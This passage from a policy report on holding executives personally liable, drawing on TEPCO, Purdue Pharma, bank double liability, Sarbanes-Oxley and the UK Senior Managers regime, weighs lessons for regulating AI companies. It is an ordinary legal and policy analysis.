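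The shareholders appealed to the Supreme Court. *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*, published in 2026, still gives the High Court's decision as the latest in their case. In January 2026, the Supreme Court dismissed appeals in nine suits by evacuees, leaving TEPCO liable but not the state. An Osaka court reached the same result on 2 September, according to 张 (2026), *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The court awarded about 90 million yen to some of the 221 claimants, who had sought 2.9 billion, and held that stricter regulation could hardly have prevented the accident.

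### How a weak official standard protects executives

The High Court found it understandable that the executives had waited, partly because government bodies had not acted on the 2002 assessment either. The Central Disaster Prevention Council, which sets national disaster plans, had left it out. Hamabe objects that the court's reasoning excuses executives who know of a serious risk as long as the danger isn't imminent. In his view, the executives in this case had received the warning and then looked for experts who would justify a delay.

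There is a reasonable case for the High Court's approach. Executives receive many warnings, most of which come to nothing, and official standards help them decide which to act on. A judge who knows the tsunami came will also find it hard to assess the forecast fairly. But this approach assumes the officials formed their view independently. NISA had asked for a calculation in 2002 and dropped the request when TEPCO resisted. If it had insisted, the 15.7-metre estimate might have existed six years earlier, and NISA might have turned it into a requirement. TEPCO's influence over its regulator therefore helped create the gap in official standards that later protected its executives in court. That influence probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since the Council planned for hazards besides nuclear accidents and had its own doubts about the forecast.

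Official approval can have the same effect under a stronger regulator. Shareholders of another utility, Hokuriku Electric, sued to stop it from restarting two reactors near the site of a 2024 earthquake. The court ruled against them because directors would not normally breach their duty by restarting reactors "after experts examined safety", according to Japan Today's *Court rejects shareholders' bid to halt planned restart of Shika reactors*. That reasoning is sensible if the review is rigorous, but if it isn't, neither the regulator nor the court protects the shareholders.

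The High Court added that courts should consider holding TEPCO's current directors liable if a similar accident happened again. Under that approach, executives could no longer argue that a disaster was unforeseeable once a similar one had happened. Frontier AI executives could still make that argument, because their industry has few official safety standards and has not had a disaster on this scale.

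### The regulator after 2012

In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission attached to the environment ministry. Its staff may not, as a rule, return to the ministries that promote nuclear power. From 2013 the authority applied new safety standards to existing reactors as well as new ones. In 2024 it rejected a restart for the first time, because an active fault might run under the reactor.

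TEPCO's other large plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, shows how the authority differs from NISA. The authority had set a deadline of October 2025 for facilities to deal with severe accidents at the plant's Unit 7 reactor. TEPCO postponed finishing them until 2029, so it would have had to shut Unit 7 down again soon after restarting it. According to *News Watch*, published by the anti-nuclear group CNIC, TEPCO therefore decided to start Unit 6 first. Under NISA, TEPCO had put off a safety review by seven years and kept its reactors running.

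The new authority still relies on operators for much of its data. In September 2026 two top executives of a Japanese nuclear operator resigned amid a scandal over tampered earthquake data, according to Hindustan Times' *Two top execs at scandal-hit nuclear plant operator resign* (2026). In 2002, nine years before the meltdown, TEPCO's chairman and president had resigned over false safety reports.

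## Purdue Pharma and the rule that convicts officers without proof of knowledge

The criminal case against TEPCO's executives failed because the courts held that they could not have foreseen such a tsunami. American food and drug law makes it easier to convict an executive. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, prosecutors need to show only that an officer had the power to prevent a violation and did not. They don't have to prove that the officer intended the violation, knew of it or took part in it. In 2007 they used the doctrine to convict three executives at Purdue, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, but the company later admitted to crimes committed over the following ten years.

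### How the doctrine works

Joseph Dotterweich ran Buffalo Pharmacal, a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Some of the drugs it shipped were adulterated (substandard) or misbranded (wrongly labelled). The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 makes it a misdemeanour for "any person" to ship such drugs. A jury convicted Dotterweich, although nobody claimed he had known about the shipments. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943).

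The majority reasoned that somebody has to bear the risk of a bad drug reaching the public, and that Congress had placed it on people who could find out what their company was shipping, because customers could not protect themselves. A company can act only through individuals, and some manufacturers had come to regard fines on the company as a licence fee. The majority declined to define which employees were responsible enough to convict, leaving that to "the good sense of prosecutors" and to judges and juries. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, arguing that guilt is personal and that courts should not convict someone for an act he knew nothing about unless Congress had clearly told them to.

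The U.S. Supreme Court set out the test more fully in *United States v. Park* (1975). Prosecutors must prove three things:

1. The company violated the Act.
2. The officer's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly.
3. He failed to do so.

An officer can argue that he was powerless to prevent the violation. He must produce some evidence for this, and the prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that he could have prevented it.

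John Park was chief executive of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with 36,000 employees and 874 shops. Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse in 1971 and again in 1972. Park testified that he had assigned sanitation to "dependable subordinates" and could have done nothing more useful. But the FDA had written to him in 1970 about similar conditions in Philadelphia, and mostly the same people were responsible for both warehouses. He therefore had reason to doubt that delegation was working. The court fined him $50 on each of five counts.

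A first offence now carries up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $100,000, or more if someone dies. A violation becomes a felony, with up to three years in prison, if the defendant intended to defraud or mislead, or has a prior conviction under the Act.

### Three months for eggs and 28 years for peanuts

In 2010, eggs from Quality Egg, an Iowa company owned by Jack DeCoster, gave an estimated 56,000 Americans salmonella. DeCoster and his son Peter, the chief operating officer, pleaded guilty as responsible officers. Prosecutors accepted that they had found nobody at the company who knew the eggs were contaminated, but the judge still sentenced each man to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine.

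Tests of the DeCosters' barns and hens had come back positive increasingly often since 2006, yet the company tested its eggs only once before July 2010. FDA inspectors later found live rodents in the laying areas and manure piled to the rafters of one building. Employees had also bribed a government inspector to release eggs he had held back. The corrupted inspections did not protect the DeCosters, because officials could trace an outbreak of that size to the farms.

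The Eighth Circuit upheld the sentences in *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), but its three judges disagreed about what the doctrine requires. The lead opinion held that an officer is punished for his own failure to act, not for his employees' conduct, and found that the DeCosters had been negligent. Judge Raymond Gruender agreed with the result but thought that prosecutors must always show negligence. Judge Arlen Beam, dissenting, called the men's conduct "almost wholly nonculpable" and pointed out that no rule had required the egg tests until July 2010. The D.C. Circuit had described the same doctrine as strict liability in *Friedman v. Sebelius* (2012). Courts have therefore not settled whether an officer who took every reasonable precaution could go to prison.

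The lead opinion also shows why lawmakers cannot simply attach long sentences to such an offence. US courts let Congress drop the mental element only if the penalty is relatively small and a conviction does not gravely damage the defendant's reputation. The Eighth Circuit considered a year in prison small enough. It cited another appeals court that had found two years too severe for a felony with no mental element.

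Proof of intent removes that limit. Stewart Parnell, the owner of the Peanut Corporation of America, received 28 years in 2015 after a salmonella outbreak that caused an estimated 22,000 illnesses and nine deaths. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Peanut Company President Receives Largest Criminal Sentence in Food Safety Case*, he and others had fabricated certificates stating that peanut products were pathogen-free, when nobody had tested them or tests had found contamination. A jury convicted him of fraud, conspiracy and obstruction of justice. His sentence was 112 times as long as each DeCoster's, although the egg outbreak made more people ill. The deaths and the customers' losses of over $100 million explain some of the difference, but he could not have received anything close to 28 years without proof of fraud.

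### The label and the examiner

The FDA approved OxyContin in December 1995. The pill releases oxycodone, a strong opioid, over about 12 hours, and the approved label stated that this slow absorption was believed to make the drug less likely to be abused. Purdue had not tested that belief in a clinical study, and users found that they could crush the pill and get the whole dose at once. Purdue's sales staff could quote the label's reassuring, FDA-approved claim until 2001, when the FDA removed it and added its strongest kind of warning.

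Curtis Wright, the medical officer who led the FDA's review, left the agency in 1997 and joined Purdue after a short time at another drug company. The journalist Patrick Radden Keefe puts Wright's first-year pay package at nearly $400,000 in *Empire of Pain* (2021), a history of the family that owned Purdue. Keefe also describes evidence, later gathered by federal prosecutors, that Purdue employees had rented a room near Wright's FDA office to help him write his reviews.

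This is one of the best-known examples of the revolving door, but the order of events doesn't prove that Wright expected a job when he approved the label. The help with drafting is more troubling because, whatever he was hoping for, it affected the review by letting the company help write the document that the FDA would use to judge its drug.

Moves like Wright's are common. In a 2016 BMJ study, Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad traced FDA reviewers of cancer and blood drugs and found that 15 of the 26 who had left the agency later worked or consulted for the drug industry. Companies may hire former reviewers for their expertise, and Bien and Prasad did not test whether those who left had been more lenient. Drug companies also pay fees that fund much of the FDA's review work, as banks paid the Office of Thrift Supervision, but unlike those banks, they cannot go to a rival agency.

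### The felony charges that prosecutors did not bring

Federal prosecutors in western Virginia spent several years investigating how Purdue had marketed OxyContin. In 2006 they wrote a confidential memorandum recommending felony charges against three executives: Michael Friedman, Howard Udell and Paul Goldenheim. The proposed charges included conspiracy to defraud the United States and could have led to prison. The New York Times reporter Barry Meier revealed the memorandum's contents in 2018. The prosecutors had cited internal messages and reports as evidence that Purdue knew of significant abuse in the drug's first years on the market, whereas its executives had told Congress they learned of the problem in 2000.

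According to Meier, senior Justice Department officials did not support the felony charges. Purdue's lawyers, including former New York mayor Rudy Giuliani, had argued the company's case to the department. It is unclear from the public record how much this influenced the officials. They may also have doubted that a jury would find intent, or preferred a certain plea to a long trial against well-funded defendants.

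The company pleaded guilty to a felony in 2007. It admitted that unnamed employees had marketed OxyContin as less addictive and less open to abuse than other painkillers, "with the intent to defraud or mislead". The three executives pleaded guilty only to misdemeanours and did not admit knowing about the false marketing. The D.C. Circuit later summarised their pleas as admissions that they had had the authority to prevent it or promptly correct it.

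| | Sanctions in the 2007 criminal case |
|---|---|
| Company | $500,000 fine, about $600 million in other payments, five years' probation |
| Each executive | $5,000 fine, 400 hours of community service, three years' probation |
| The three executives together | About $34.5 million in pay to give up |

The heaviest sanction came from the Department of Health and Human Services, which can exclude people from federal health programmes. The programmes then refuse to pay for anything an excluded person supplies, so few drug companies can employ one. The usual exclusion for a misdemeanour is three years, but the department's inspector general began with 20. He reduced it to 15 because the men had helped law enforcement combat abuse of OxyContin, and an appeals board lowered it to 12. The D.C. Circuit ruled that the department could exclude them because their offence was connected with fraud,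 but it sent the case back because the department had not adequately explained why the exclusion should last so much longer than usual.

The appeals board had cut three years because it found no substantial evidence in the record that the crimes had harmed patients. The case had ended in a plea, so the board had no trial evidence to consider, and it reached a finding that sounds absurd given the later history of OxyContin. The narrow plea therefore also weakened the next enforcer's case.

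### Purdue after the pleas

The company charged in 2007 was the Purdue Frederick Company, an affiliate of Purdue Pharma, so Purdue Pharma itself could keep selling OxyContin to patients in federal health programmes. The drug's annual US sales rose from roughly $1 billion in 2007 to about $3 billion in 2010. Part of that rise came from patent settlements that removed cheaper copies from the market, so the rise isn't proof that the pleas had no effect on marketing.

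Purdue's second guilty plea is better evidence. In November 2020 Purdue Pharma admitted three felonies, including a conspiracy to defraud the United States that began in May 2007, the month of the first pleas. It had told the Drug Enforcement Administration that it was guarding against illegal diversion of its pills while it marketed them to doctors it had good reason to suspect of diversion. It had also paid illegal kickbacks to encourage prescriptions. Prosecutors charged no executive this time. A judge sentenced the company on 28 April 2026, and KTVU's *$7.4 billion Purdue Pharma, Sackler family opioid settlement now in effect* puts the penalties at $5.5 billion. Purdue was bankrupt, and the Justice Department had agreed to collect only a small part of the penalties so that more money would go to other creditors.

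Removing the need to prove knowledge did not prevent any of this, because it made one charge easier to prove without making prosecutors bring the harder one. The rule may even have made a lenient outcome easier to defend, since prosecutors could convict all three executives and present the result as individual accountability. Without it, they would have had to charge the executives with a felony, find some other minor offence or let them go.

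In the earlier deterrence example, a felony charge has a 40 per cent chance of success and a sanction worth $100 million to the executive, so its expected cost once filed is $40 million. A misdemeanour charge that always succeeds would need a sanction worth $40 million to deter equally well. The Purdue executives gave up an average of $11.5 million each, so the exclusion and the damage to their names would have to be worth another $28.5 million. For some executives they might be, but Massachusetts later alleged in a lawsuit that Purdue's directors had voted to pay Friedman $3 million and Udell $5 million after their pleas.

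### The Sackler family

Members of the Sackler family owned Purdue and sat on its board, but prosecutors charged none of them in 2007 or 2020. The doctrine might have covered a director with real authority over marketing, but it does not make shareholders criminally liable merely for profiting.

The owners responded to the 2007 case by taking money out of Purdue. Over the next decade the family withdrew about $11 billion, which the US Supreme Court later put at roughly 75 per cent of the company's assets. The family says nearly half went on taxes. When states, cities and victims sued in large numbers, the company had too little money left to pay them, and it filed for bankruptcy in September 2019.

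The family then tried to use Purdue's bankruptcy to end the lawsuits against its members, who had not filed for bankruptcy themselves. Under a plan that a bankruptcy court approved in 2021, the Sacklers would pay $4.3 billion over nine years. In return, the court would block claims against them, even by people who had not agreed to the deal. The Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Announces Purdue Pharma to Dissolve Today* (2026) describes the appeal by eight states, the District of Columbia and the US Trustee, a part of the Justice Department that supervises bankruptcies. A district court threw out the plan in December 2021, and the family raised its offer to as much as $6 billion.

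In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four, in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma*, that bankruptcy law does not let a court, without the claimants' consent, extinguish claims against people who are not bankrupt. Justice Brett Kavanaugh warned in dissent that the ruling could leave victims with nothing, because a race to sue the Sackler family might use up the money.

Instead, the parties negotiated a larger settlement of $7.4 billion, with about $900 million from Purdue and $6.5 billion from the Sacklers. A federal judge approved it in November 2025, according to ABC Color's *La farmacéutica Purdue Pharma cierra tras resolver demanda por la crisis* (2026), and it took effect on 1 May 2026.

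| Sackler payments | Amount |
|---|---|
| May 2026 | $1.5 billion |
| May 2027 | $500 million |
| May 2028 | $500 million |
| May 2029 | $400 million |
| Later years | About $3.6 billion |

The Sackler family can no longer sell opioids in the United States, and it and Purdue must publish more than 30 million documents. Purdue has closed. Its successor, Knoa Pharma, belongs to a nonprofit foundation, and a court order bars Knoa from lobbying, according to the New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James Announces Shutdown of Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma*. Claimants who refused to release the Sacklers can still sue them. Finance News Network's *Purdue Pharma Re-emerges as Nonprofit Entity* reports that most of the money goes to governments and $865 million goes to individual victims, some of whom have complained about obstacles to payment.

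The Supreme Court's ruling achieved less than the increase from $4.3 billion to $6.5 billion suggests, since the offer had already reached $6 billion and the new payments run for longer. Still, the appeals clearly led the family to offer more. The states could bring civil claims without a federal prosecutor's permission, and the nine governments that held out obtained more than the first deal had offered. Reaching that result took nearly seven years from the bankruptcy filing, and no member of the family has faced a criminal trial.

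### Is the doctrine fair, and do prosecutors use it?

Supporters of the doctrine argue that it gives officers a reason to look for violations. Where guilt depends on knowledge, an executive is safer if she doesn't learn of them. The responsible officer rule removes that advantage. In *Park*, the U.S. Supreme Court said officers have a duty to "seek out and remedy violations" and to set up measures that prevent them. The argument is plausible, but the Purdue and DeCoster cases cannot test it because they concern companies where prevention failed. Court records would not show the companies where the doctrine led officers to look harder and prevent violations.

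Critics reply that the rule punishes people for their job titles. In *Time for Supreme Court Review of Corporate “Status Crime” Legal Doctrine* (2012), the Washington Legal Foundation used the Purdue executives as its example. It claimed that employees had committed the fraud without the executives' knowledge and that the exclusion amounted to a lifetime ban. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in *United States v. DeCoster* that the Constitution does not allow prison for a strict liability offence, even if it allows fines.

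The second argument is stronger than the first. *Park* requires that an officer had real authority and failed to use it, so a title alone is not enough. Park and the DeCosters had also received warnings before prosecutors charged them. The Purdue executives are a poor example of innocent men, because the prosecutors who investigated them believed they could prove felonies. But no court tested that belief, and the law did not require the prosecutors to test it. An innocent officer could have entered the same plea as a guilty one, which leaves the public unsure whether the three men deserved prison or no conviction at all.

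The federal government publishes no regular count of convictions under the doctrine. Many do not appear in court opinions because most officers plead guilty and do not appeal. In the leading cases, seven of the 12 convicted officers received prison sentences, none longer than nine months.

| Case | Officers convicted | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Dotterweich, drugs, 1943 | 1 | None |
| Greenbaum, eggs, 1943 | 1 | 3 months |
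| Park, food warehouse, 1975 | 1 | None |
| Purdue, painkillers, 2007 | 3 | None |
| Synthes, bone cement, 2011 | 4 | 9 months |
| DeCoster, eggs, upheld 2016 | 2 | 3 months |

The Eighth Circuit cited only two earlier cases in which courts had upheld prison terms for such officers, Greenbaum and Synthes, which were 68 years apart. That list is not complete, and it would not include small cases that ended in fines.

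The FDA has tried to encourage more prosecutions. In 2010 its commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, told Congress that the agency would make more use of misdemeanour charges against executives. According to *DeCoster Rehearing Denied*, a note by the law firm Katten, the FDA also removed from its manual a requirement that an executive have known of the violation and taken part in it. While that requirement stood, the agency had declined to use the doctrine's power to convict executives without proof of knowledge. But the FDA can only recommend criminal cases, and the Justice Department decides whether to bring them.

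### What the doctrine needs from a statute

The doctrine depends on an existing crime. Congress made selling adulterated or misbranded food and drugs an offence that requires no proof of knowledge, and the courts then decided which officers shared the company's guilt. No federal statute makes it a crime to release an unsafe AI model, so a prosecutor could not use the doctrine after an AI incident unless the company had broken some other law of this kind. The penalties in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are civil and apply to the developer, so they would not give prosecutors a crime to charge officers with.

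The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act also sets standards for products and lets inspectors check them. An inspector can enter a warehouse, find rodents and send the chief executive a letter, which later helps to show that he could have acted. American evaluators of AI models have no legal right to enter and no agreed limit for most dangerous capabilities. Without these, a court would struggle to find that a company had committed a violation, let alone that an officer should have prevented it.

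It is easier to copy the test of whether an officer had authority to prevent the violation, and the defence that the officer was powerless to do so. Congress made responsible corporate officers liable to prosecution under the Clean Water Act and the Clean Air Act, although the main crimes in those laws require negligence or knowledge. A legislature could do the same in an AI law, but prosecutors would still decide whom to charge and with what.

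## Do executives behave differently when they are personally liable? Two tests from finance

A fair test of whether personal liability makes executives more careful compares executives who had a lot to lose with similar executives who had less. The Purdue and egg cases could not provide that comparison, but historians of American banking have come close to it. The certificates that US chief executives have had to sign since 2002 offer a weaker test, because the rule reached all the large listed companies at about the same time and left few others for comparison.

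### Bankers and their wedding dates

Under the common law, a wife's money and other movable property became her husband's when they married, so his creditors could take it. In the nineteenth century the New England states passed laws that protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors if the couple married afterwards. Two bankers could therefore run similar banks in the same state, under the same rules, and stand to lose very different amounts if their banks failed, depending on when they had married.

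*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) uses this difference to study New England banks from 1867 to 1880. The difference creates a natural experiment, in which events outside the researchers' control split similar people into groups roughly as random assignment would. Few bankers can have chosen when to marry based on how they would later run a bank.

Banks whose managers had married after a law passed took more risk. They borrowed more relative to their capital, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and were slower to admit losses. A bank can hide a loss by renewing a loan that the borrower cannot repay ("evergreening"). In the depression of 1873 to 1878, these banks lost more capital and deposits.

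Koudijs and colleagues found the largest effects among the bankers whose liability had fallen most. Youth alone would not explain that pattern, although managers who married later were also likely to be younger, and younger people may take more risks. A bank that wanted to take more risks might also have preferred managers with protected assets, in which case the law would have changed who ran the bank as well as how they ran it.

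The researchers found no evidence that protecting bankers had raised investment in their counties, although the usual defence of limited liability is that it encourages useful investment. An earlier study by Koudijs and Salisbury, of similar laws in the American South in the 1840s, found that protected households invested more if most of their property came from the husband, and less if most came from the wife, presumably because lenders could no longer claim her share and so lent less.

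### A second bill for shareholders

For much of this period, American bank shareholders also faced double liability. If a bank failed and could not pay its depositors, the owner of a share with a face value of $100 could lose the share and owe up to another $100. Congress applied this rule to national banks in the 1860s and ended it in the 1930s. Many states imposed it on the banks they chartered.

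*Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline* (Anderson, Barth and Choi, 2018) sets out the logic in a model, which can be illustrated with invented figures. A bank has $10 million from shareholders and $90 million from depositors. It can make safe loans, which have a 90 per cent chance of being worth $115 million and are otherwise worth nothing, or risky loans, which have a 50 per cent chance of being worth $140 million and are otherwise worth nothing. The safe loans are worth more on average, $103.5 million against $70 million, but the shareholders keep only what remains after the depositors are repaid their $90 million.

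| What shareholders can expect | Safe loans | Risky loans |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary limited liability | $22.5m | $25m |
| Double liability, fully collected | $21.5m | $20m |
| Double liability, 52% collected | $22.0m | $22.4m |

With limited liability, shareholders do better from the risky loans because depositors bear most of the loss. A second bill of $10 million makes the safer loans the better choice for shareholders, but if they expect to pay only about half of it, they go back to the risky loans.

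*Shareholder Double Liability and Depositor Losses in Failed National Banks* (Tufts and Tufts, 2021) reports that the officials who wound up failed national banks demanded $181 million from shareholders between 1865 and 1937 and collected $95 million, or 52 per cent. The rate ranged from 16 per cent in the District of Columbia to 85 per cent in Delaware. Some insiders "sold" their shares to associates who could not pay. Congress had created the liability without saying how to enforce it, so courts spent decades closing such gaps. They ruled, for example, that a shareholder could not escape liability by owning the bank through a holding company.

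The amounts collected from owners understate the effect of double liability if fear of having to pay made owners close weak banks before they failed. National banks went into voluntary liquidation 5,907 times, about 41 per cent of all charters granted, and Tufts and Tufts note that other researchers attribute this to double liability. Some of those owners would presumably have closed an unprofitable bank anyway.

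### Did double liability make banks safer?

The best evidence for personal liability comes from the Great Depression. *Shareholder liability and bank failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) compared about 4,200 state-regulated banks of similar size in neighbouring states with different liability rules. Banks with ordinary limited liability were 29 per cent more likely to get into distress. They were also 20 per cent more likely to suspend business permanently and 69 per cent more likely to end in a takeover, a common fate for failing banks, according to a summary of the research under the same title (Aldunate, 2021).

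Anderson and colleagues found a less favourable result. They compared banks in New York, where both national and state banks had double liability, with banks in New Jersey, where only national banks did. All the banks belonged to the Federal Reserve System and had to meet the same capital and reserve requirements. Between 1925 and 1929, double liability made no significant difference to how much cash or capital the banks held. During the Depression, however, the banks with ordinary liability lost deposits faster, by an extra 2.75 percentage points every six months.

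Their explanation is that double liability protects depositors as well as threatening owners. Depositors who expect shareholders to cover their losses have less reason to watch the bank or to withdraw money when they hear bad news. The bank then has less to fear from taking risks, which may cancel out its owners' caution. Earlier studies disagreed. Some found that banks with double liability operated with less capital, while *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking* (Grossman, 2001) found that they took less risk but could still fail when distress was widespread.

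The two Depression studies conflict less than they seem, because Aldunate and his colleagues also found no difference in borrowing or cash before the crash. They infer greater caution from what happened afterwards, and suggest that banks with ordinary liability had made worse loans or gambled once losses began. But calmer depositors could also explain part of the 29 per cent, since a bank that avoids a run is more likely to survive whether or not its managers were careful.

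Aldunate suspects that the benefit came mainly from managers, who typically owned a lot of their own bank's shares. A passive investor with 50 shares could do little about a bad loan except sell. The New England evidence fits this explanation, because the law there changed the exposure of the people making the loans.

### Signing for the accounts

The second test began with the collapse of Enron, an energy trader, and WorldCom, a telephone company. Both had published false accounts, and their chief executives said they had not known. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002, which requires the chief executive and the finance chief of every listed company to certify its reports in two ways.

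Section 302 requires two officers to certify each annual and quarterly report. According to the text in Counsel Stack's *Corporate responsibility for financial reports*, each officer certifies that he or she has reviewed the report and that, "based on the officer's knowledge", it contains no untrue or misleading statement of a material fact. The officers also take responsibility for internal controls, the procedures meant to bring important information to them. They must tell the auditors about serious weaknesses in those controls and any fraud by managers. The SEC enforces this section through civil cases.

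Section 906 makes a false certificate a crime. The officer states that a report complies fully with securities law and fairly presents the company's finances. FindLaw's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports* gives two levels of punishment:

- An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the requirements faces up to $1 million in fines and 10 years in prison.
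- An officer who does so wilfully, which usually means knowing that the act is unlawful, faces up to $5 million and 20 years.

Both levels require proof that the officer knew the report was defective, so signing carelessly is not a crime under section 906. It also would not have been a crime under the perjury clause that California dropped from SB 1047.

### The acquittal of Richard Scrushy

Richard Scrushy founded and ran HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals based in Alabama that overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. In 2003 he became the first chief executive charged with false certification. All five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty and testified against him. His lawyers argued that these subordinates had deceived him and were lying to get lighter sentences. In June 2005 a jury acquitted him on all 36 counts.

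His signature proved that he had vouched for the accounts but not what he knew, so the prosecution still depended on witnesses with a motive to blame him. Four years later, in a suit that shareholders brought on HealthSouth's behalf, an Alabama judge held him responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay $2.88 billion. No one could have collected that much from him, but the shareholders had won without needing a prosecutor or proof beyond reasonable doubt.

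Prosecutors have seldom used section 906 since. They can usually charge an executive who lies about the accounts with securities fraud, which carries up to 25 years, or wire fraud, which carries up to 20. The certificate helps them little, because they must still prove that the executive knew the report was false. Angelo Mozilo of Countrywide and Kerry Killinger of Washington Mutual both signed certificates before their companies collapsed, and neither faced a criminal charge.

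Section 304, a less famous part of the Act, avoids the problem of proof. If misconduct leads a company to correct its accounts, the SEC can recover the bonuses and profits from selling shares that the two officers received in the year after the false accounts appeared. A federal appeals court held in 2016 that the misconduct need not be their own. Maynard Jenkins, the former head of the car parts retailer CSK Auto, returned $2.8 million in 2011 although the SEC did not accuse him of taking part in the fraud. But only the SEC can use section 304, so shareholders cannot sue under it if the agency does nothing.

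### Did certification change anything?

In June 2002, shortly before the Act, the SEC ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear that their recent accounts were accurate. Two studies used share prices to test how investors reacted. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem found no unusual movement when companies certified or failed to. Beverly Hirtle, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, looked only at large banking groups and found that their shares rose when they certified. Banks' accounts are hard for outsiders to check, so investors may learn more from an executive's oath at a bank than at other companies.

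Reporting became more cautious. Gerald Lobo and Jian Zhou found that after 2002 companies reported lower profits where accounting rules left them a choice, and recognised losses sooner. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found that managers manipulated profits less through accounting choices but more through business decisions, such as cutting research or offering heavy discounts at the end of a quarter to reach a profit target. These decisions can damage the business more than a flattering estimate would, but the accounts are accurate, so an executive can sign them safely.

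None of this evidence separates the effect of the certificate from that of other changes at the time. The same Act created a new overseer for auditors and required large companies to have their internal controls audited, and Enron's collapse had frightened executives and auditors. The evidence is consistent with signing having an effect, but it is much weaker than the evidence on the New England bankers.

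### An automatic bill or a signature

| | Double liability | Sarbanes-Oxley certificate |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | The bank cannot pay its debts | A false report |
| What someone must prove about the person | That he owned shares | For a crime, that he knew the report was false |
| Who acts | The official winding up the bank | A prosecutor, or the SEC in a civil case |
| What the person can lose | Up to the face value of his shares | Money and up to 20 years in prison |
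| Effect on information inside the company | None required | Managers must have a system for passing problems up |

A banker was liable once his bank failed, regardless of his conduct, so a friendly supervisor had few opportunities to spare him. But someone still had to collect the money. Anderson and colleagues note that double liability was enforced more strictly at national banks than at state banks, so even a nearly automatic rule was less effective under a weaker enforcer.

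In the deterrence calculation at the start of this report, a certificate helps with detection but does little for the probability of enforcement. Many chief executives now ask the heads of their divisions to sign internal certificates before signing their own, which leaves a record of who vouched for what. The record can also protect the chief executive, who can cite the division heads' signatures as a reason for having believed the accounts.

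### The costs of making executives liable

Executives who fear personal ruin may reject risks that are worth taking. Leonce Bargeron, Kenneth Lehn and Chad Zutter found that American listed companies cut research and capital spending relative to foreign companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Other parts of the Act, such as its compliance costs, could have caused this rather than personal liability, and the finding does not show that the lost projects were worthwhile. A liability law for a dangerous technology would be intended to produce some of that caution.

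Liability can also make posts harder to fill. James Linck, Jeffry Netter and Tina Yang found that after the Act and other reforms of the time, premiums for directors' and officers' insurance doubled and directors' pay rose, particularly at smaller companies. Boards recruited fewer serving executives and more lawyers, financial experts and retired executives. Directors do not sign the certificates unless they are also the chief executive or finance chief, so these findings are only indirect evidence about the people who sign.

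A company can pay executives more to compensate them for personal liability without removing their incentive to be careful. Suppose a careful executive has a 0.1 per cent chance of a $100 million sanction and a reckless one has a 10 per cent chance. An extra $100,000 in pay would cover the careful executive's expected loss, but the reckless one's expected loss would be $10 million. Indemnification would weaken the incentive because it pays out when the executive is sanctioned. A harder problem is that the people least worried by liability may be overconfident or have few assets to lose. No study cited here measures how often they replace better candidates.

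Executives still have a reason to stay ignorant under Section 906, because guilt depends on knowledge. A jury may treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but prosecutors must prove that it was deliberate. Section 302 addresses this more practically by requiring officers to state that they have a system for bringing them bad news. If an executive never set one up, the signed statement is false, and an investigator can check whether the system exists.

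### From small banks to AI companies

The New England study supports the general claim that people take fewer risks with other people's money when they could lose their own household's wealth. That probably applies to AI executives too, but the effect may differ in size. A nineteenth-century banker ran a small firm, knew many of its borrowers and could lose much of what his family owned, whereas the head of an AI company oversees thousands of staff, may be a billionaire and could cause harm many times larger than any personal fortune.

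The trigger is harder to copy. Bank failures were common, and each left depositors owed a sum of money. An AI model could injure many people while its developer stayed solvent, and a court might need years to decide whether the model had caused the harm. A legislature could instead make executives and large shareholders pay when victims' claims exceeded what the company and its insurers could pay. It would also need a new way to calculate what they owed. The old rule used the face value of shares, which many modern American companies set at a fraction of a cent, so a founder would owe almost nothing under it.

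A certificate would be easier to introduce, but financial certificates rest on decades of accounting standards and an outside audit. If a chief executive certified that a model was "safe", a prosecutor would first have to show what "safe" meant. Narrower statements would be easier to test, such as that the company ran the evaluations in its safety plan, that the signatory read the results, and that the company answered every employee's report of a serious danger.

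## Named managers in British banks and online platforms

Since 2016, British banks have had to file a statement before a senior manager starts work, setting out which parts of the business that person will answer for. If something later goes wrong, investigators already know which manager was responsible for that area. An American chief executive who certifies the accounts, by contrast, vouches for a report that already exists.

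The Senior Managers and Certification Regime was a response to the 2008 crisis, for which very few British bankers were penalised. HBOS, a large mortgage lender, needed a rescue, but regulators punished only one of its executives, Peter Cummings, who received a £500,000 fine and a ban. A parliamentary commission reported in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped responsibility by claiming ignorance or blaming collective decisions.

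### How the regime works

Two regulators run the regime. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat customers and behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers. Fees from regulated firms fund both, but a British bank cannot switch to a rival regulator and take its fees with it, as an American thrift could in the 2000s.

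National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026) divides the regime into three parts. Regulators must approve people in the most senior roles before they start. Firms must certify every year that other staff who could do significant harm are fit for their jobs. Almost everyone must follow conduct rules, such as acting with integrity.

Each senior manager also has a statement of responsibilities and a duty of responsibility. To punish a manager under that duty, a regulator must prove three things:

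1. The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
2. The manager was responsible for that area of the business at the time.
3. The manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably have been expected to take to prevent the breach.

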